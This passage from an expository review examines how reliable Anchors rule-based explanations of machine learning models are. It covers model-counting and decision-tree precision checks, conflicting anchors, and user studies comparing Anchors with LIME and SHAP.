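Anchors is designed to return rules that have a high probability of meeting the threshold under its own distribution D, so a rule can have exceptions. The solver's check fails a rule for any exception, whether the rule is wrong on one input in a million or on half of them. The solver also considers every combination of column values, including ones that hardly occur in the data, such as a husband whose sex is recorded as female. Ignatiev and colleagues say the failures are unsurprising for a local method. Their percentages show that an anchor is not a guarantee, but they don't measure how often it is wrong.

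### Counting the exceptions

In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019) measured how often anchor rules are wrong for binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal signals are all either 1 or −1. They wrote each network as a logical formula and estimated each anchor's precision by counting the formula's solutions.

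Exact counting was too slow even for these small networks, so the study used an approximate counter. The counter is formally guaranteed only to come within a factor of 1.8 of the true count in 80% of runs. In earlier tests, however, its typical error was about 4%, which is small compared with the gaps the study found.

In one formal check, researchers computed anchors for 300 randomly chosen rows from each of three tabular data sets. The precision that Anchors reported averaged more than 0.99. For the income data, the precision found by counting inputs differed from the reported value by 0.34 on average, which puts the typical true value at about 0.65. The gap shrank when they counted only inputs that differed from the explained row in at most half of the columns the anchor left free.

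These counts measure how often a rule fails, but they address only part of the reply because they weight every combination of values equally, while Anchors draws real rows. The best evidence for real rows, again from tables, is Ribeiro and colleagues' 2018 experiment with simulated users. Their program applied each anchor to every matching row of a separate test set and checked the rule's prediction against the model's.

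| Data set (tabular) | Gap between reported and counted precision, all inputs | Gap for inputs near the explained row | Precision on real test rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.34 | 0.20 | 95.6% |
| Loans | 0.13 | 0.08 | 96.7% |
| Recidivism | 0.25 | 0.21 | 93.4% |

The comparison is rough because the last column is for an ordinary neural network, not a binarized one. It still suggests that anchors describe a model well on rows like those in the data and much less well on unusual combinations. With text and UNK replacement, the reported precision is instead measured on strange texts, though the reader usually wants to know about normal ones.

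Simulated users also tried LIME. One applied its weights to every row and predicted the model's output correctly only 66% to 81% of the time. Another made a prediction only when LIME's probability was above a cutoff, tuned on the test set to match the anchors' precision. These cutoffs ranged from 67% to 91%, and a real user would have no way to find them. Even with the tuned cutoffs, neither LIME nor anchors consistently covered more rows.

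On average, a single anchor covered between 1.1% and 28.6% of the test rows, so a reader who wants to understand the whole model needs several. The paper gives a procedure for picking a set of anchors that together cover as many rows as possible. Ten anchors chosen this way could cover about half of the rows.

### Exact precision on decision trees

*Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) removed most of the mismatch between distributions. The researchers used decision trees, for which exact precision is easy to compute, and treated all inputs as equally likely. They ran Anchors twice on up to 500 rows from each of seven tabular data sets, once with samples from the training data and once with uniformly random samples. The required precision was 0.95.

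| Data set (tabular) | Anchors, training data: length / exact precision | Anchors, uniform samples: length / exact precision | Shortest rule with a precision of at least 0.95: length / exact precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 7.0 / 76.8% | 10.0 / 93.7% | 6.2 / 98.4% |
| dermatology | 4.8 / 32.9% | 13.1 / 87.2% | 4.1 / 99.7% |
| kr-vs-kp | 7.9 / 69.4% | 3.6 / 97.3% | 3.9 / 98.1% |
| letter | 13.2 / 71.3% | 13.7 / 66.3% | 8.0 / 99.6% |
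| soybean | 8.6 / 33.6% | 19.2 / 75.0% | 6.4 / 99.8% |
| spambase | 6.3 / 63.3% | 28.0 / 65.3% | 3.7 / 96.1% |
| texture | 16.5 / 32.2% | 17.5 / 31.6% | 5.4 / 99.3% |

The low figures in the first column of results are partly due to the choice of D, because these anchors were built for real rows and tested on uniform ones. The anchors built from uniform samples don't have this mismatch. Their average precision was higher on five of the seven data sets, but it reached 95% on only one.

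These anchors were also longer than necessary. On spambase, they fixed 28 columns on average and had a precision of 65%, while the shortest valid rules fixed fewer than four and had a precision of 96%. Finding those rules requires access to the tree, which Anchors doesn't have.

Binning may explain part of the shortfall, because Anchors fixes a range of values while the exact calculation fixes a single number. If so, that part would not apply to text, which has no numbers to bin. Results were also more favourable in Lopardo and colleagues' experiment on reviews, where, for a small decision tree, the default code returned the same anchors as an exhaustive search. But nobody in these studies computed the exact precision of anchors for a large tree that classifies text, although the same method would work.

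### Anchors that contradict each other

The running example has two anchors, {not, bad} for a positive prediction and {not, good} for a negative one. The sentence "The food is not good, but the service is not bad" contains all three words, so both rules apply. The model can give only one class, so at least one rule must be wrong for this sentence.

Ribeiro and colleagues thought such conflicts unlikely because each anchor has high precision and their procedure for picking several anchors favours ones that overlap little. If a conflict did occur, they would alert the user, recommend further investigation and perhaps suggest a higher precision threshold.

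High precision limits conflicts between two rules when both are measured on the same inputs. Suppose two rules with opposite predictions each cover 10% of a collection and have a precision of 0.95. Each rule then fails on 0.5% of the collection. At least one rule must fail wherever both apply, so they can overlap on at most 1% of the collection. This limit does not hold for text anchors from two different sentences, because each anchor's precision is measured on altered versions of its own sentence.

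In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) repeated the 2018 experiments on the three tabular data sets with four types of model. They computed anchors for all the validation rows and used a solver to find conflicts, which are pairs of anchors that have opposite predictions but could apply to the same input. All 12 combinations of data set and model had conflicts. Among pairs with opposite predictions, the share in conflict ranged from 0.25% for a random forest on the recidivism data to 9.38% for logistic regression on the loan data.

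They suggest that more accurate models produce fewer conflicts. The loan data are an awkward case for this idea, because logistic regression had by far the highest share of conflicting pairs there, even though its test accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of the best model's. (It had the fewest conflicts in absolute number, 54, because it also had far fewer distinct anchors.)

Two anchors with opposing predictions count as conflicting if any possible input satisfies both, however unrealistic that input is. Text anchors would do as badly as possible on this measure, because someone can always write a text that contains the words of both anchors. Conditions on tabular data can exclude each other, such as an age below 28 and an age above 37. For text, it would be more useful to count how many real documents satisfy two opposing anchors. A higher precision threshold would probably reduce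 that number, but also reduce coverage.

### The 2018 study with students

Anchors is supposed to help people predict what a model will do. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. Two tasks used tabular data, one on income and one on recidivism. The students saw ten predictions without explanations, then predicted the model's output for ten new rows. They then saw two explanations, one at a time, and predicted the output for ten new rows after each. The other two tasks used a system that answers questions about pictures. For each of two pictures, the students predicted the system's answers to 20 questions before and after seeing an explanation.

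The students could answer "I don't know", and the researchers asked them to predict only when very confident. Precision in this study is the share of predictions that were right, and coverage is the share of cases in which the students made a prediction.

| Task | Explanation | Precision | Coverage | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | none | 54.8% | 79.6% | 29.8 |
| | one from LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 28.5 |
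| | one anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 13.0 |
| Recidivism | none | 83.1% | 63.5% | 35.7 |
| | one from LIME | 98.1% | 55.4% | 24.6 |
| | one anchor | 97.8% | 24.6% | 14.4 |
| Picture 1 | none | 61.5% | 39.8% | 18.7 |
| | one from LIME | 57.5% | 71.5% | 8.6 |
| | one anchor | 93.0% | 31.9% | 5.4 |
| Picture 2 | none | 68.4% | 30.8% | 13.9 |
| | one from LIME | 76.3% | 54.2% | 11.1 |
| | one anchor | 98.9% | 27.3% | 3.7 |

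With one anchor, students made predictions in fewer than half of the cases, but at least 93% of those predictions were right. On the income data, they predicted correctly in about 43% of all cases with an anchor and 61% with LIME (precision multiplied by coverage). LIME also led to wrong predictions in about 28% of cases, while the anchor led to none. Anchors are therefore better when a wrong prediction would do serious harm, and LIME is better if any prediction is preferable to none.

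A second anchor raised coverage to 62.3% on the income data and 45.4% on the recidivism data. Precision on the income data fell to 87.4%, slightly below the 89.9% for two LIME explanations. On the recidivism data, precision was 95.8% with two anchors and 72.9% with two LIME explanations.

The times support the claim that anchors take little effort. Students were faster with one anchor than with one LIME explanation on all four tasks, and many said that applying a rule was easier than combining weights. But the study didn't compare short rules with long ones. The anchors had between one and five conditions, and the reported results don't separate them by length. Reading two anchors instead of one made students a little faster on the income data and slower on the recidivism data. The study therefore provides little evidence about how much effort each additional word adds, although the objective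 minimises length on the assumption that longer rules take more effort.

### Tests in which everyone must answer

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, objected that the 2018 design let people skip cases, which favours explanations that apply to very few inputs, and that people can often predict a model's output just by guessing the true label. They therefore required an answer for every case and chose cases so that the model was right on half of them. They also measured each person's accuracy on the same cases with and without explanations.

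Thirty-two trained undergraduates took part in two tests on the income data and on sentences from film reviews, which a neural network classified by sentiment. In one test, participants predicted the model's output for new inputs. In the other, they saw an input with the model's prediction and then predicted its output for an edited version.

| Data | Accuracy before explanations | Change with Anchors | Change with LIME |
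|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (text) | 62.7% | +1.7 points (± 9.4) | +1.0 points (± 9.6) |
| Income (tabular) | 70.7% | +5.0 points (± 8.6) | +11.3 points (± 8.8) |

The figures in brackets are 95% margins of error. Only LIME on the income data showed a clear benefit. For text, the anchors result is compatible with anything from a drop of about 8 points to a gain of about 11. Anchors may still help with text, but any benefit was too small to detect with 181 responses.

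One film review case shows why anchors can be unhelpful in this kind of test. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was {bittersweet}. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the prediction became negative. The anchor applies only when "bittersweet" is present, so it gave participants no help with the edited version. They had to guess, whereas students in the 2018 study could answer "I don't know".

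The 2018 study rewards people for recognising when a rule doesn't apply, whereas the 2020 study penalises a method for every case its rules don't cover. Hase and Bansal also didn't use the procedure for picking anchors with high joint coverage, partly because it was unclear whether it helps with text.

### A text task without familiar clues

People already have a good idea of which words make a review positive. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) chose a task that people know less about, in which classifiers label documents as written by a human or by a language model. An anchor might be the rule that a document containing "delve" gets the label "machine" in 70% of cases.

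Participants first saw a detector's decisions on some documents and predicted its decisions on others. They then saw explanations of the decisions on the first group and predicted the decisions on the second group again. Because a rule about one document may be irrelevant to another, the researchers paired documents with similar explanations.

SHAP, which scores each word using ideas from game theory, helped participants most. LIME made their predictions worse, although they rated it the most useful of the three methods. Participants' accuracy with anchors fell between the two. In the 2020 study, too, ratings of an explanation did not predict whether people answered correctly. In 2018, 21 of the 26 students also preferred anchors to LIME, but these findings make that preference weaker evidence that anchors work better.

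Schoenegger and colleagues found that replacing words at random made documents look more human-written to the detectors. If Anchors alters texts in a similar way, a "human" prediction will tend to stay the same whichever words the anchor fixes, while a "machine" prediction will need a longer rule. The difference in length would then come from the alterations, not from how many words the detector relied on.

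### Precision and trust in the model

Even a correct precision figure is easy to misread. *Dataset resulting from the user study on comprehensibility of explainable AI algorithms* (2024) describes a study with mushroom data in which participants saw an anchor stating that the AI would predict "edible" with 97.2% certainty for mushrooms meeting all the listed conditions. A reader could take this as a 97.2% chance that such a mushroom is safe to eat. But the figure measures only how consistently the model predicts "edible" for these mushrooms, and those predictions may be wrong.

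High precision can even be a reason to distrust a model, because the more precise a rule is, the more consistently the model's predictions match it. One anchor that Ribeiro and colleagues found in the recidivism data predicts rearrest for unmarried black men who have one to five prior offences and committed a crime that was not against property. They conclude that using this model for bail decisions would be unfair.

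*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), a later study of six ways to display explanations, including Anchors, suggests that people can draw this conclusion. It reports that greater comprehension went with lower trust when the models were biased. Lower trust is the right response to a biased model, so a study that counted higher trust as success would rate the wrong explanations as better.
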